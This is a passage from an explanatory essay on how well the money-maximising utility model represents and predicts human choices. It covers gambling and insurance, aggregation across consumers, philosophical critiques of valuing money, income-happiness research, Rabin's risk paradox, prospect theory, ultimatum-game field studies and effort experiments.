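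The weak point is the measure of happiness. If illness makes everyone's answers more alike, perhaps because pain dominates how they feel whatever they own, the survey will show a smaller gap in happiness between rich and poor. We couldn't easily tell whether money had become less useful or the answers had become less sensitive to it. The estimate is still better evidence than the usual assumption that health doesn't change how useful money is, which economists make mostly for convenience.

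### Insurance and lottery tickets

Many people insure their homes and also buy lottery tickets, although both cost more than they pay out on average. A utility curve that is concave everywhere can explain the insurance but not the tickets. The English economist Alfred Marshall had concluded that people don't maximise utility when they make risky choices. In *The Utility Analysis of Choices Involving Risk* (1948), Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage argued that he should instead have dropped the assumption that the value of further money always falls. Without that assumption, people who buy both could be maximising utility.

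Friedman and Savage proposed a utility curve that is concave, then convex, then concave again (Appelbaum and Katz, *Market Constraints as a Rationale for the Friedman-Savage Utility Function*). Friedman and Savage suggested that the concave parts might correspond to different social positions and the convex part to movement between them. A labourer might insure against falling further into poverty and still gamble on becoming a shopkeeper.

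A purchase that can't be divided can produce this shape. Suppose a woman has 40,000, her utility is the logarithm of her money, and owning a shop would add 2 to her utility. The shop costs 50,000. A lottery ticket costs 100 and gives her one chance in 1,000 of winning 80,000, so it returns 80 on average. If she couldn't buy the shop, the ticket would lower her expected utility. Because she could buy it with her winnings, a win adds more than twice as much utility as it otherwise would, and she buys the ticket. She also faces a 1 in 500 chance of losing 30,000 in a fire. She would pay up to about 111 for cover against an average loss of 60, because a fire would leave her on the steep lower part of the curve. The proof that v is concave doesn't apply to her because she can't buy part of the shop.

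The same curve implausibly predicts that a slightly richer woman, with 50,000, would stake 30,000 on a fair coin toss, since a win would let her buy the shop and have 30,000 left. Harry Markowitz raised this kind of objection in 1952: people of middling wealth don't generally look for large, even bets. He proposed that the bends in the curve move with the wealth a person is used to. A woman with 50,000 would also do better to borrow a little than to gamble, if a bank would lend to her. This fits Appelbaum and Katz's suggestion that market constraints explain the convex part of the curve.

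Lottery purchases can also be explained without a convex part of the curve. People may enjoy the week of daydreaming that comes with a ticket, or overestimate a very small chance of winning. Schilirò (2017), in *Economics versus psychology*, sees Friedman and Savage's article as part of the process by which the theory of choice separated economics from psychology. Their curve fits purchases of both insurance and lottery tickets without any study of what gamblers think, but without such study it is hard to tell whether people buy tickets because their utility curve has a convex part or because they enjoy the daydreaming.

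*All About Concave and Convex Agents* claims that people spend about ten times as much on welfare as on lottery tickets, and infers that they are mostly concave. The comparison is weak evidence about individual curves, because taxpayers don't decide one by one how much to redistribute. Still, most people spend little on tickets, which suggests that a concave curve is a fair approximation for studying home insurance. It is a worse approximation for studying people trying to raise enough money to buy a first shop.

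### Treating a population as one person

Economists often apply the model to a whole country as if it were one large household. This needs a further assumption, even if everyone in the country is a perfect maximiser.

Suppose Ruth and Karl have 100 each and both prices are 1. Together they buy 100 units of petrol. If Ruth gives Karl 50, she buys 10 and he buys 120, 130 in total. Their combined income is still 200, so no single shopper whose purchases depend only on prices and total income could have bought both 100 and 130 units.

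The economist Terence Gorman worked out in 1953 when this problem doesn't arise. Maffezzoli (2015), in *Aggregation*, states the condition in terms of indirect utility. Each household i, with wealth wᵢ, must have

vᵢ = aᵢ(p) + b(p)wᵢ

The term aᵢ can differ between households, but b has to be the same for all of them. Each household must also buy some of every good, which already fails if some people don't drive. By Roy's identity, the amount that household i buys of good j is

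−(∂aᵢ/∂pⱼ)/b − wᵢ·(∂b/∂pⱼ)/b

Since b is the same for everyone, so is the amount by which purchases rise with wealth. Simsek (2009), in *14.452 Recitation Notes*, explains that people then spend additional income in the same way no matter who receives it. The households' combined purchases therefore depend only on their total wealth. Ruth and Karl fail the condition because Karl spends 80 of every additional 100 on petrol and Ruth spends 20.

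Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2015) describe the conditions for treating a population as a single rational consumer as very demanding, and trace the earliest results to Giovanni Antonelli in 1886. The conditions require, for example, that a cleaner and a surgeon spend an extra 1,000 on the same things, which would be odd. LaFrance's *Aggregation Theory for Incomplete Systems* credits John Muellbauer with a less restrictive version in the 1970s, in which the relationship between purchases and income can be a curve rather than a straight line. The group then behaves like one person whose income may differ from the average. Crossley and Low's formula for a constant γ belongs to Muellbauer's class, so the budget surveys that count against a constant γ also count against this way of combining consumers.

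A similar problem arises with risk. Two investors with 100,000 each follow the Merton–Samuelson rule. The one with a γ of 3 holds 51 per cent in the stock fund and the one with a γ of 5 holds 31 per cent, so together they hold about 82,000 in the fund. If 50,000 passes from the more cautious investor to the other, their combined holding rises to about 93,000, and the population appears to have become bolder even though neither investor's attitude to risk has changed.

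These difficulties matter less if the distribution of income stays the same. As long as Ruth and Karl have equal incomes, they buy exactly what two copies of a person with utility x^0.5·y^0.5 would buy, so an economist who sees only their combined purchases can predict them perfectly. But a price change affects this average person differently from either Ruth or Karl. If petrol doubles in price, the average person needs about 41 per cent more money to be as well off as before. If a government raised both incomes by 41 per cent, Ruth would be as well off as if prices had stayed the same and her income had risen by 23 per cent, and Karl as if his had fallen by 19 per cent.

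## In what sense the model misrepresents what people value

The money-maximiser model may predict what a person buys and still misrepresent what she values, much as the average shopper misrepresents Ruth and Karl. Critics bring at least three charges against it:

1. The model has the wrong object. Money is a means, and the model treats it as an end.
2. It has the wrong scope. It leaves out whatever money can't buy.
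3. It has the wrong form. People value things in several different ways, and the model puts them all on one scale.

An economist can answer one charge and still face the others. Suppose she reads the curve as indirect utility, so that money counts only for what it buys. This answers the charge about the object, but the woman with the sick father still wants something no shop sells. The economist can answer the charge about scope by adding his company to the utility function. But she then assumes that the woman ranks his company above, below or exactly level with any given salary, and critics who make the charge about form reject that assumption.

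### Money as a means

In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle looks for the good that a human life aims at. He quickly rejects wealth because it is "merely useful as a means to something else". He finds pleasure and virtue more plausible because people choose them for their own sake, although he doesn't think either is the final answer.

Suppose we ask the man selling his car why he wants 8,000. He says he wants to buy a boat so that he can spend Sundays on the lake with his daughter. He may have no further reason, and he doesn't seem to need one. If he had said he wanted 8,000 just to have it, we would wonder whether he had understood the question.

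Aristotle allows wealth to be an end of a limited kind. *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I* opens with a list of arts and their ends: medicine aims at health, shipbuilding at a vessel, and economics, which then meant managing a household, at wealth. A shipbuilder can aim at building ships without thinking that ships are the purpose of life. An observer can likewise treat wealth as a person's goal when she chooses a pension fund, and is mistaken only in assuming that it is also her goal when she chooses a husband.

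The web page *Reasons for earning money* quotes a passage of the *Politics* in which Aristotle defines riches as instruments for use in a household or a state, and argues that no art needs unlimited instruments. A carpenter with enough good saws, for example, gains nothing from another. The money-maximiser's curve flattens but never stops rising, so on this view it is wrong about the very rich, even as a summary of what money does for them. A defender can reply that money, unlike a saw, can buy almost any instrument. This is a good reply to the claim that there is a limit, but a defender who makes it accepts that money is an instrument.

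### How a means can become an end

Mill, in *Utilitarianism*, agreed that money is originally no more desirable than a "heap of glittering pebbles". But he thought people who associate money with the things it buys can come to want it for itself. His evidence was that the desire to possess money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing while other desires fade. For such a person, money has become part of happiness, because having it makes him happy and lacking it makes him unhappy. Mill thought power, fame and virtue can change from means to ends in the same way.

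We can't easily tell who has reached this state. An old man who goes on saving may be afraid of a nursing-home bill, or want to leave something to his children. To find out, we could offer him a bank balance in his name that nobody could ever spend. If he would give up a holiday for it, he wants money as an end. But he might still not fit the concave curve. The usual argument for concavity is that people make their best purchases first, which gives no reason for extra money to matter less to someone who doesn't intend to buy anything.

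G. E. Moore attacked Mill's account in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and Moore asked how coins could be part of a pleasant feeling. Mill might answer that the pleasure of owning the coins is part of happiness, but then the miser wants the coins for that pleasure, and money is still a means. Moore also accused Mill of confusing what people desire with what is desirable, an objection that matters more for the money-maximiser model. A miser may want money for its own sake while his friends think, perhaps rightly, that his life is worse for it. Mill's observation can therefore support the claim that some people want money as an end without showing that money is good for them as an end.

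In *Magnitude-sensitive preference formation*, Srivastava, Vul and Schrater model how someone could learn to value money from experience, without any inner sense of how much a sum is worth. In their model, a person values a sum by how it compares with the sums she has come across. Suppose the last ten prices she saw were 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 and 20. A sum of 2 covers five of them, 4 covers seven, 8 covers eight and 16 covers nine. Each further unit adds less value on average, because small prices are more common than large ones.

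The model assumes that people prefer more money to less, so it doesn't explain that preference, but it does offer a rival explanation for the shape of the curve. If Srivastava and colleagues are right, the curvature depends on the prices a person has seen, and may be weak evidence of how much extra money would improve their life.

People could also have evolved a taste for money itself. Many economists object to putting money directly into a utility function, because they think a theory should derive money's value from what it does. *The Evolution of Monetary Equilibrium* (Norman, 2019) examines whether evolution could produce a taste for paper currency that has no use of its own. Suppose two people receive food on alternate days and can't store it. If both accept paper as payment, they can pass it back and forth and both eat every day. If neither accepts it, each goes hungry every other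 day, yet neither gains by being the only one to accept it. Norman shows that when people tend to trade with others like themselves, evolution favours those who give some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as they do, and such people end up using money. People who get utility from the paper itself can survive for the same reason. This result is theoretical and doesn't show that anyone has this taste.

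### Sympathy and commitment

Economists can add a missing source of satisfaction to the utility function as another term, but Amartya Sen argued in *Rational Fools* (1977) that some of what moves people is not a source of satisfaction. If he is right, the charge about scope is harder to answer. He was criticising the assumption that people pursue their own interest in everything they do, and he distinguished two ways in which they depart from it.

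Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. A person acts from sympathy when someone else's welfare affects her own. If hearing about torture makes you feel sick and you act to stop it, you are acting from sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it, that is commitment. A committed person may knowingly choose an option that leaves her worse off than she could have been.

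The woman who stays near her father could be acting from sympathy or commitment. Perhaps the thought of him alone would spoil her new life in the other city. Or perhaps she would be happier there and would soon stop worrying, but she promised her mother that she would look after him. Suppose a cousin could falsely convince her that her father was thriving without her. If she acts from sympathy, the lie would give her what she wants from staying, as far as her own welfare goes, but if she acts from commitment, it would only trick her into breaking her promise.

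A sufficiently general utility function can describe both women's decisions to turn down the extra 20,000. But suppose an economist treats the 20,000 as a measure of how much each woman benefits from staying. She may be right about the woman who acts from sympathy, but she is wrong about the woman who acts from commitment, who may be worse off for staying. An economist can define a person's interest as whatever that person chooses, but then people pursue their own interest by definition, and saying that they do gives no information about how well their lives are going.

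Sen concluded that a single ranking of options is too thin a description of a person, and proposed adding rankings of rankings, which he called metarankings. The man who asks his sister to look after his wages ranks gambling above saving every Saturday night, but he would rather have the preferences of a man who doesn't want to gamble. Neither his bets nor his bank balance would show this metaranking, but his request to his sister is evidence of it.

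This criticism also applies to models that include friendship and leisure as well as money, if they assume that whatever a person chooses is best for her.

### Values that resist a common scale

Even a list of everything a person cares about may not settle how she ranks her options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where she faces a severe risk of poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better.

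A utility function u allows only three possibilities. Either the first country has the higher number, or the second does, or the two are equal. Suppose they are equal. Then adding 100 a year to her income in the second country must make it better than the first:

u(second country + 100) > u(second country) = u(first country)

But an extra 100 a year in one country or the other would probably not settle the matter for her, so she isn't indifferent between them either. The philosopher Joseph Raz used this kind of test in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) to identify incommensurable options, where neither is better and they are not equally good. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls this a preferential gap and cites experiments as evidence that real people have such gaps.

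A defender of utility functions can say that she has a preference but hasn't worked it out yet, or that her judgement is too imprecise to register 100 a year. This is hard to rule out, because she will eventually go or stay, and an observer will see a choice either way. But that choice doesn't show that she ranked the country she chose higher. A less demanding model could use a range instead of a single number. If political freedom is worth between 5,000 and 30,000 a year to her, she emigrates if the gain is above 30,000 and stays if it is below 5,000. Between the two, the model predicts only that she will find the choice hard.

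Raz also described cases where people object to the exchange itself. Many people would take a job that keeps them away from their spouse for a month, but would be indignant if someone offered them the same money just to spend the month apart. Elizabeth Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) offers the explanation that people value things in different ways, such as using a tool, respecting a colleague or loving a child, and each way has its own norms. Selling a month of one's marriage treats the marriage as something to use. An economist can accommodate this by counting "having sold time with my spouse" as part of the outcome, but only someone who already understands what marriage means to the people in it would know to add that.

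Similarly, the main complaint in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* is that preferences are "thin", meaning that a preference is only a ranking of options and leaves out the reasons for it. Human values mostly involve "thick" concepts, such as beauty, health or honesty, which both describe and evaluate a thing. Suppose a man turns down a job at a tobacco company that pays 15,000 more than his present one. He might also turn down a job at a brewery if he objects to selling harmful products, but he might accept it if he refused the tobacco job because his father died of lung cancer. He gives up the same 15,000 in both cases, so the figure can't be used to tell which reason he had.

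*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* finds it useful but insufficient to treat each thick concept as a feature of an option and let the utility function combine the features. Judging whether an action is helpful, for example, requires working out what another person is trying to do and whether the action gets them closer to it. The paper instead proposes modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates her options by each of her values, then weighs the values against one another where she can, and finally decides, even if some comparisons remain open. The emigrant might judge one country freer and the other safer, be unable to settle how much safety a given amount of freedom is worth, and still choose between them.

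The paper acknowledges that utility functions are useful because they are compact, and that every richer representation needs more computation or more data to learn. An insurer's customers have already agreed to exchange money for money, so incommensurable values seldom arise and the insurer has no reason to use a richer representation.

### Income and happiness

In *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, Kahneman and Deaton (2010) analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of Americans. Gallup asked people whether they had felt emotions such as enjoyment, worry and sadness during much of the previous day, and to rate their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. Ladder ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of income. Daily emotions also improved with income, but only up to about 75,000 dollars a year.

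Kahneman and Deaton also compared income with other circumstances. In the table below, the difference associated with a high income (roughly four times as much as a low one) counts as 1:

| Circumstance | Positive feelings yesterday | Rating on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| College degree | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| Weekend | 1.13 | 0.01 |
| Long-term health condition | −1.36 | −0.48 |
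| Headache yesterday | −4.45 | −0.78 |
| Yesterday spent alone | −7.13 | −0.75 |

A day alone was associated with a loss of positive feelings seven times as large as the gain from a high income, but with a smaller difference on the ladder than income was. Part of the contrast arises because the headache, the solitude and the feelings all occurred on the same day. Even so, how much money matters compared with company depends heavily on which question researchers ask.

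Money also seemed to reduce the distress that came with misfortunes. Among people earning at least 3,000 dollars a month, 38 per cent of those with headaches reported worry or sadness, against 19 per cent of those without. Among people earning less than 1,000, the figures were 70 and 38 per cent.

Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found that average happiness rose with the logarithm of income just as steeply above $80,000 as below it. He prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their phones at random moments and collected over 1.7 million answers, on a continuous scale, to the question "How do you feel right now?"

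The two sides then reanalysed the phone data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, found a plateau, but only among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent, whose happiness rose with income up to about 100,000 dollars and then hardly at all. In the middle of the distribution, happiness kept rising at much the same rate, and among the happiest people it rose faster. The earlier survey had missed this because most people gave the happiest possible answers to its yes-or-no questions. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that money may not relieve the miseries that remain above 100,000 dollars, such as bereavement or depression.

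The effect of income was also small. Median happiness was about five points out of 100 higher among people with incomes of $250,000 than among those with incomes of $15,000, or a little over one point for each doubling of income. The correlation between log income and average happiness was 0.09, so income accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in happiness between people.

Killingsworth has since reported that the rise continues among the wealthy. His *Money and Happiness* (2024) compared 33,269 Americans with two samples of wealthy people, of 49 and 2,129 people, and found the wealthy substantially happier. Xataka On's *To No One's Surprise, a Recent Study Has Revealed That Money Does* notes that he published it himself, without peer review. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*, he takes the continuing rise as evidence against the worry that people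 aren't pursuing what makes them happy.

His surveys compare different people at one time, so they can't show whether money makes people happier or happier people earn more. Lottery wins are better evidence of cause. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw and found that large prizes produced lasting gains in life satisfaction, but significantly smaller effects on happiness and mental health.

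If we knew for certain that money makes people happier, this would support the claim that money stands in for other things they value. It wouldn't show that they value money for itself, just as the benefits of insulin don't show that diabetics value insulin for itself. Some of Killingsworth's other results also support the stand-in claim. People's sense of control over their lives statistically accounted for 74 per cent of the link between income and happiness, although a cheerful temperament could make people feel both happier and more in control. The link was also more than four times as steep for people who considered money important as for those who didn't, so a single curve for everyone hides large differences. People who equated money with success were less happy on average, and Killingsworth found no income at which equating the two went with greater happiness.

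In these results, happiness rises with the logarithm of income, which implies a curvature of γ = 1 if every point on the happiness scale is worth the same. If going from 70 to 71 matters less to people than going from 40 to 41, the true γ is higher. Estimating γ from happiness also assumes that happiness is all that people want from money.

### What people would choose to improve

The economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones tested this last assumption in 2012. They asked people to choose between pairs of imagined lives and to say which of the two would make them happier. In one pair, one job paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep, while the other paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and allowed only six. People's choices matched their predictions about happiness 83 per cent of the time. When the two differed, their choices also reflected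 things such as a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their families' happiness and social status.

These choices were hypothetical, but in 2014 the same economists published a survey of 561 American medical students who had just made a real decision with large consequences for their careers. The students had submitted their rankings of hospital training posts. Those rankings implied trade-offs between features of the posts, such as prestige, that differed substantially from the trade-offs implied by how happy the students expected to be in each post.

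Benjamin, Heffetz and Kimball, with Nichole Szembrot, also tried to measure directly what people want. They compiled 136 aspects of well-being from the work of philosophers, psychologists and economists, then asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between options that improved different aspects. They used the answers to estimate how much people valued a small improvement in each aspect relative to the others. Happiness and satisfaction with life scored highly, but so did aspects involving family, health, security, freedom and living by one's values.

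These surveys are good evidence that people would give up something they value for things a bank balance doesn't record. They are weaker evidence about what people value for its own sake. A respondent may choose more security only because she wants her children to be safe, in which case security is a means, like money. People may also exaggerate how much they care about being good. The estimates concern small improvements on people's current situations, so health could score low among healthy people who would give up almost anything to avoid losing it.

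### Two replies from economists

Economists often reply that the model was never a description of values, which answers all three charges for those who use it only to predict. *Making economics more human* (Oxford University Press) recalls experiments in which rats switched from one drink to another when the first required more presses of a lever. The economists who ran them weren't interested in why the rats switched, just as those who developed revealed preference weren't interested in why shoppers switch from butter to margarine. A theory that covers both rats and shoppers doesn't describe what is distinctive about human wants.

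But economists also use the curve to judge policies. Suppose a tax takes 1,000 from a surgeon with 200,000 and gives it to a cleaner with 20,000. With a γ of 1, an extra unit of money is worth ten times as much to the cleaner as to the surgeon, so the tax seems to do a great deal of good. This conclusion is about how much money contributes to people's lives, so an economist who draws it, or a programmer who gives the curve to a machine as a goal, can't defend the model by saying that it only predicts.

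The other reply is that money can express any consistent preference, including preferences for things other than money. Let e(p, u) be the least a person has to spend at prices p to reach the utility u. The money-metric utility of a basket x is then

e(p, u(x))

which is the smallest sum that would buy her something just as good. Since a higher utility costs more to reach, this measure ranks baskets exactly as she does. Take a basket of 20 units of petrol and 80 restaurant meals, with both prices at 1. It is worth 100 to Ruth, because it is what she would buy with 100. To Karl, who cares far more about petrol, it is worth only about 44.

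This does not answer the charge about the object, because a unit of measurement is not the thing measured. An economist could divide both figures by the price of gold and state them in grams, and nobody would conclude that Ruth and Karl value gold. The figures also depend on the reference prices. If the reference price of petrol doubles, the same basket is worth about 115 to Ruth and 76 to Karl, so the gap shrinks from 56 to 39 although neither the basket nor their tastes have changed.

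Money-metric utility does better on scope, since an economist can ask what salary would make up for leaving a sick father. But there may be no such salary. Suppose the woman earns 50,000, her γ is 2, and the utility she gets from being with her father adds to the utility she gets from money. Then even unlimited wealth would add no more utility than she gained when her pay rose from 25,000 to 50,000. If being with him is worth more to her than that rise was, no sum is enough, although her preferences are consistent. As for form, the measure needs a complete ranking, so it gives at best a range for the emigrant who can't rank her two countries.

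The translation also needs information the money-maximiser model leaves out. The economist has to know Karl's tastes to work out that the basket is worth 44 to him, and she can't learn them from γ. With a quadratic utility function over a hundred goods, she would need all 5,149 numbers that the model was meant to make unnecessary.

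## How well the model predicts what people do

An economist who uses the money-maximiser model only to predict behaviour can accept that it misrepresents what people value. But the model must then predict well, because that is its only defence as an "as if" theory. It predicts best for large sums and experienced traders, and worst for small bets and for how people divide money between themselves and others.

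### Small bets and large ones

Suppose a woman with 100,000 dollars can bet on the toss of a fair coin, winning 110 dollars or losing 100. If her γ is 2, the upper limit that Chetty inferred from hours of work, the bet is worth as much to her as a certain gain of about 4.89 dollars, so the model predicts that she takes it. Many people would refuse. For the model to predict a refusal, her γ has to be just over 90. But with a γ that high at every level of wealth, she would refuse to risk about 770 dollars on a coin toss even if she could win a billion.

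Changing the shape of the utility curve doesn't solve the problem. Suppose someone maximises the expected value of any concave function of wealth, and at every level of wealth she refuses a 50-50 bet to lose 100 dollars or win 110. Rabin (2000) shows in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* that she must also refuse every 50-50 bet that risks 1,000 dollars, whatever the prize.

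Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, give a simple proof of a slightly weaker result. Refusing the bet at wealth w means that

u(w + 110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 100)

Because u is concave, each of the 110 dollars she might win is worth at least u′(w + 110), and each of the 100 she might lose is worth at most u′(w − 100). It follows that

110 × u′(w + 110) ≤ 100 × u′(w − 100)

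So whenever she becomes 210 dollars richer, the value of a further dollar falls to 10/11 of what it was, or less. Let a dollar be worth 1 to her at her present wealth. The first 210 dollars of a prize are worth at most 210, the next 210 are worth at most 10/11 as much, and so on. Even an infinite prize is then worth no more than

210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 2,310

In the other direction, each 210 dollars she loses costs her at least 1.1 times as much as the 210 before. A loss of 1,680 dollars is eight of these steps and costs at least

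210 × (1 + 1.1 + … + 1.1⁷) ≈ 2,402

This is more than any prize can be worth, so she refuses. Rabin's tighter proof brings the loss down from 1,680 to 1,000.

The curve has to bend sharply within a few hundred dollars to explain why she refuses the small bet. If it bends that sharply everywhere, the value of an extra dollar falls absurdly fast. If she became 21,000 dollars richer, another dollar would be worth less than a thirteen-thousandth of what it is worth to her now.

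As Gelman (2005) points out, the key assumption is that she refuses the small bet over a wide range of wealth, when she might accept it if she were richer. The range doesn't have to be unlimited. Rabin also considers someone who refuses to risk 100 dollars to win 105 whenever her lifetime wealth is below 350,000 dollars. Above that level, he assumes only that her utility curve never bends upward. The model still implies that, at 340,000 dollars, she would refuse an even bet to lose 4,000 or win 635,670. The online essay *Risk aversion does not explain people's betting behaviours* gives a similar example of a man who has 15,000 dollars and would refuse to risk 50 dollars to win 55 until he had 20,000. The model implies that he would refuse an even bet to lose 1,500 dollars or win 150,000.

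One reader of the essay replied that he would refuse the small bet for a different reason. He thought a stranger who offers good odds on a coin probably knows something about the coin. This is a sensible explanation for refusing bets in the street, but it is less convincing in a laboratory where experimenters throw dice.

Rabin thinks the diminishing value of extra money probably explains much of people's caution about large risks, and that expected utility is adequate for understanding why they insure against them. The model can therefore account for a household that insures its 300,000 house against fire. But his argument counts against using the same utility curve to explain why a driver pays extra to avoid a deductible of a few hundred dollars.

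### Gains instead of wealth

Cox and Sadiraj reply that Rabin's argument refutes only one version of expected utility theory. The theory's axioms do not specify what the prizes are, so utility could depend on how much a person gains or loses rather than on their total wealth. Refusing the 100/110 bet at every level of wealth then establishes only one fact about the utility curve, because the gain and the loss are the same each time. Cox and Sadiraj give an example of a utility function under which a person would refuse this bet but accept an even bet to lose 1,680 or win 3,412.

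This reply gives up one of the model's most useful predictions, because if only gains and losses matter, the owner with 400,000 and the owner with 4,000,000 will pay the same for fire cover. Cox and Sadiraj's function is a straight line for losses, so neither owner would pay more than 600, the average loss. They offer it only as a counterexample and suggest a function of both initial wealth and the gain. But an observer would then have to learn how the two interact, not just a single γ.

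If utility depends on gains and losses, people might also choose differently when the same final sums are described differently. Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Resolving Rabin's paradox* with 77 students in Rotterdam. First, 88 per cent refused an even bet to win 11 euros or lose 10. The students then faced two versions of one choice. In both, the safe option left them with 11 euros, and the gamble left them with 22 or 1 at roughly even odds. In the first version, they received 11 euros and could keep it or take a gamble that would win 11 or lose 10, and 78 per cent refused the gamble. In the second, they received 1 euro and could take another 10 for certain or gamble on getting 21 or nothing, and 62 per cent refused.

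No function of final wealth can explain that difference. Bleichrodt and colleagues go further and conclude that what people regard as a loss is the only cause of Rabin's paradox. This seems too strong, since most students refused the gamble even when none of its outcomes looked like a loss. Some students may have thought of the certain 10 euros as already theirs, as Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest, but the experiment can't show how many did.

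### Prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the best-known alternative, prospect theory, in 1979. In a simplified form, a gamble that gains G with probability p and loses L with probability q has the value

w(p) × u(G) − λ × w(q) × u(L)

Here u measures the value of a gain or loss relative to a reference point, usually what the person has now. A loss matters λ times as much as a gain of the same size, and estimates of λ are often around 2. The function w replaces each probability with a weight, which is typically larger than the probability when the probability is small.

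If λ is 2 and we leave out the other two effects, the 100/110 bet has a value of 55 − 100 = −45, so the person refuses it. An even bet to lose 1,000 or win 2,500 has a value of 1,250 − 1,000 = 250, so she accepts it. Her caution about small bets therefore doesn't imply absurd caution about large ones.

Kahneman and Tversky's evidence came from imagined choices. Most people preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, but most also preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. Both probabilities in the second pair are a quarter of those in the first, so anyone who maximises expected utility must choose the same prize both times, whatever the shape of their utility curve. In another pair of questions, one group imagined receiving 1,000 and the other 2,000. Both groups then chose between ending up with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending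 up with 1,000 or 2,000. Most of the first group, choosing between gains, took the certain sum, while most of the second, choosing between losses, gambled.

These results came from samples of 64 to 141 people. Ruggeri and 31 co-authors (2020) put 17 of the original 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing only the currencies and amounts. When they pooled the countries, 16 of the 17 questions gave the original result. Within single countries, 247 of 304 effects were statistically significant in the original direction, but 77 per cent were smaller than in 1979.

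The replication is strong evidence that people depart from expected utility in these ways. It is weaker evidence for prospect theory's formula, because another theory might explain the same departures. Cox and Sadiraj argue that prospect theory would face its own version of Rabin's problem if people refused enough small gambles that involved only gains. Prospect theory also requires more information, because an observer has to find λ and the shape of w and know what the person regards as their starting point. A worker who gets a bonus of 2,000 may regard it as a gain or, if she expected 3,000, as a loss.

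### Dividing money with a stranger

In the ultimatum game, a money-maximiser accepts any positive offer, but students refuse an offer of 20 per cent about half the time. A student who makes a generous offer may still be maximising money. If the sum is 100, offering 20 leaves her with 80 half the time, an average of 40, while offering 50 leaves her with 50 if nobody refuses an equal split.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, report what happened when researchers took the game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The players were mostly anonymous to each other, and the sum was worth a day's wages or more. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. This is part of what they found:

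| Society | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Hadza, large camp (Tanzania) | 40% | 5 of 26 |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 51% | 0 of 51 |

In the ultimatum game, the Machiguenga who received offers behaved almost exactly as the model predicts. The Aché who made offers did not, because they most often offered half although nobody refused even the low offers. Where the researchers could estimate the most profitable offer, people in every society except the Hadza offered more than that on average. The Hadza who received offers often refused substantial sums, so no society fitted the model in both making and responding to offers.

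The Gnau and their neighbours the Au also refused offers of more than half. In many New Guinea societies, accepting a large gift puts a person in the giver's debt, and Henrich and colleagues suggest that players worried about incurring such a debt in the game. An observer who knew only that the Gnau like money would have had no reason to expect these refusals.

Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies by how much people relied on market exchange and how much they gained from working together. Societies that ranked higher on either measure tended to make higher offers, and the two rankings together accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in average offers. The market result contradicts the expectation that markets turn people into money-maximisers. But the sample contained only about 15 societies, and a society that trades a lot may differ from others in many other ways.

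People might care less about fairness when it costs them more. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *'Economic Man' in Cross-cultural Perspective*, cite experiments in which stakes as high as three months' income hardly changed the results, and some people turned down 20 per cent of 400 dollars. Steffen Andersen, John List and colleagues later ran an experiment in villages in north-east India, with stakes of up to about 1,600 hours' pay and instructions written to encourage low offers. As the stakes rose, people became much less likely to refuse an offer of the same percentage, and at the highest stakes almost nobody refused. The model may therefore predict responses to very large offers quite well, even though it fails when the sum is a day's wages.

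### Pay, charity and fines

Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope tested how well money predicts effort. In an experiment published in 2018, 9,861 people working online earned a point each time they pressed the "a" and "b" keys in turn, and had ten minutes to score as many as they could. Everyone received a flat payment of a dollar, and DellaVigna and Pope varied what people got on top of it. Some of the average scores were:

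| What each 100 points earned | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,521 |
| 0.1 cent | 1,883 |
| 1 cent | 2,029 |
| 4 cents | 2,132 |
| 10 cents | 2,175 |
| 1 cent for the Red Cross | 1,907 |
| 10 cents for the Red Cross | 1,918 |
| A 1 per cent chance of a dollar | 1,896 |

In DellaVigna and Pope's key-pressing experiment, more pay always produced more effort. They fitted a simple model to the scores at 0, 1 and 10 cents, using pay, dislike of effort and some motivation to work for nothing, and it predicted the score at 4 cents very closely. But a person who cared only about money and disliked pressing keys would have scored nothing without the bonus. People also worked hard for the Red Cross, and hardly any harder when their work earned it ten times as much, as if they valued helping but gave little attention to how much they helped. The model correctly predicts the direction of the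 response to pay and roughly its size, but it needs an additional number for the motivation to work for nothing.

Prospect theory did worse at predicting how people respond to small probabilities. Under the theory, people give these too much weight, so a 1 per cent chance of a dollar should have motivated them more than a certain cent, which is worth the same on average, but the chance motivated them less.

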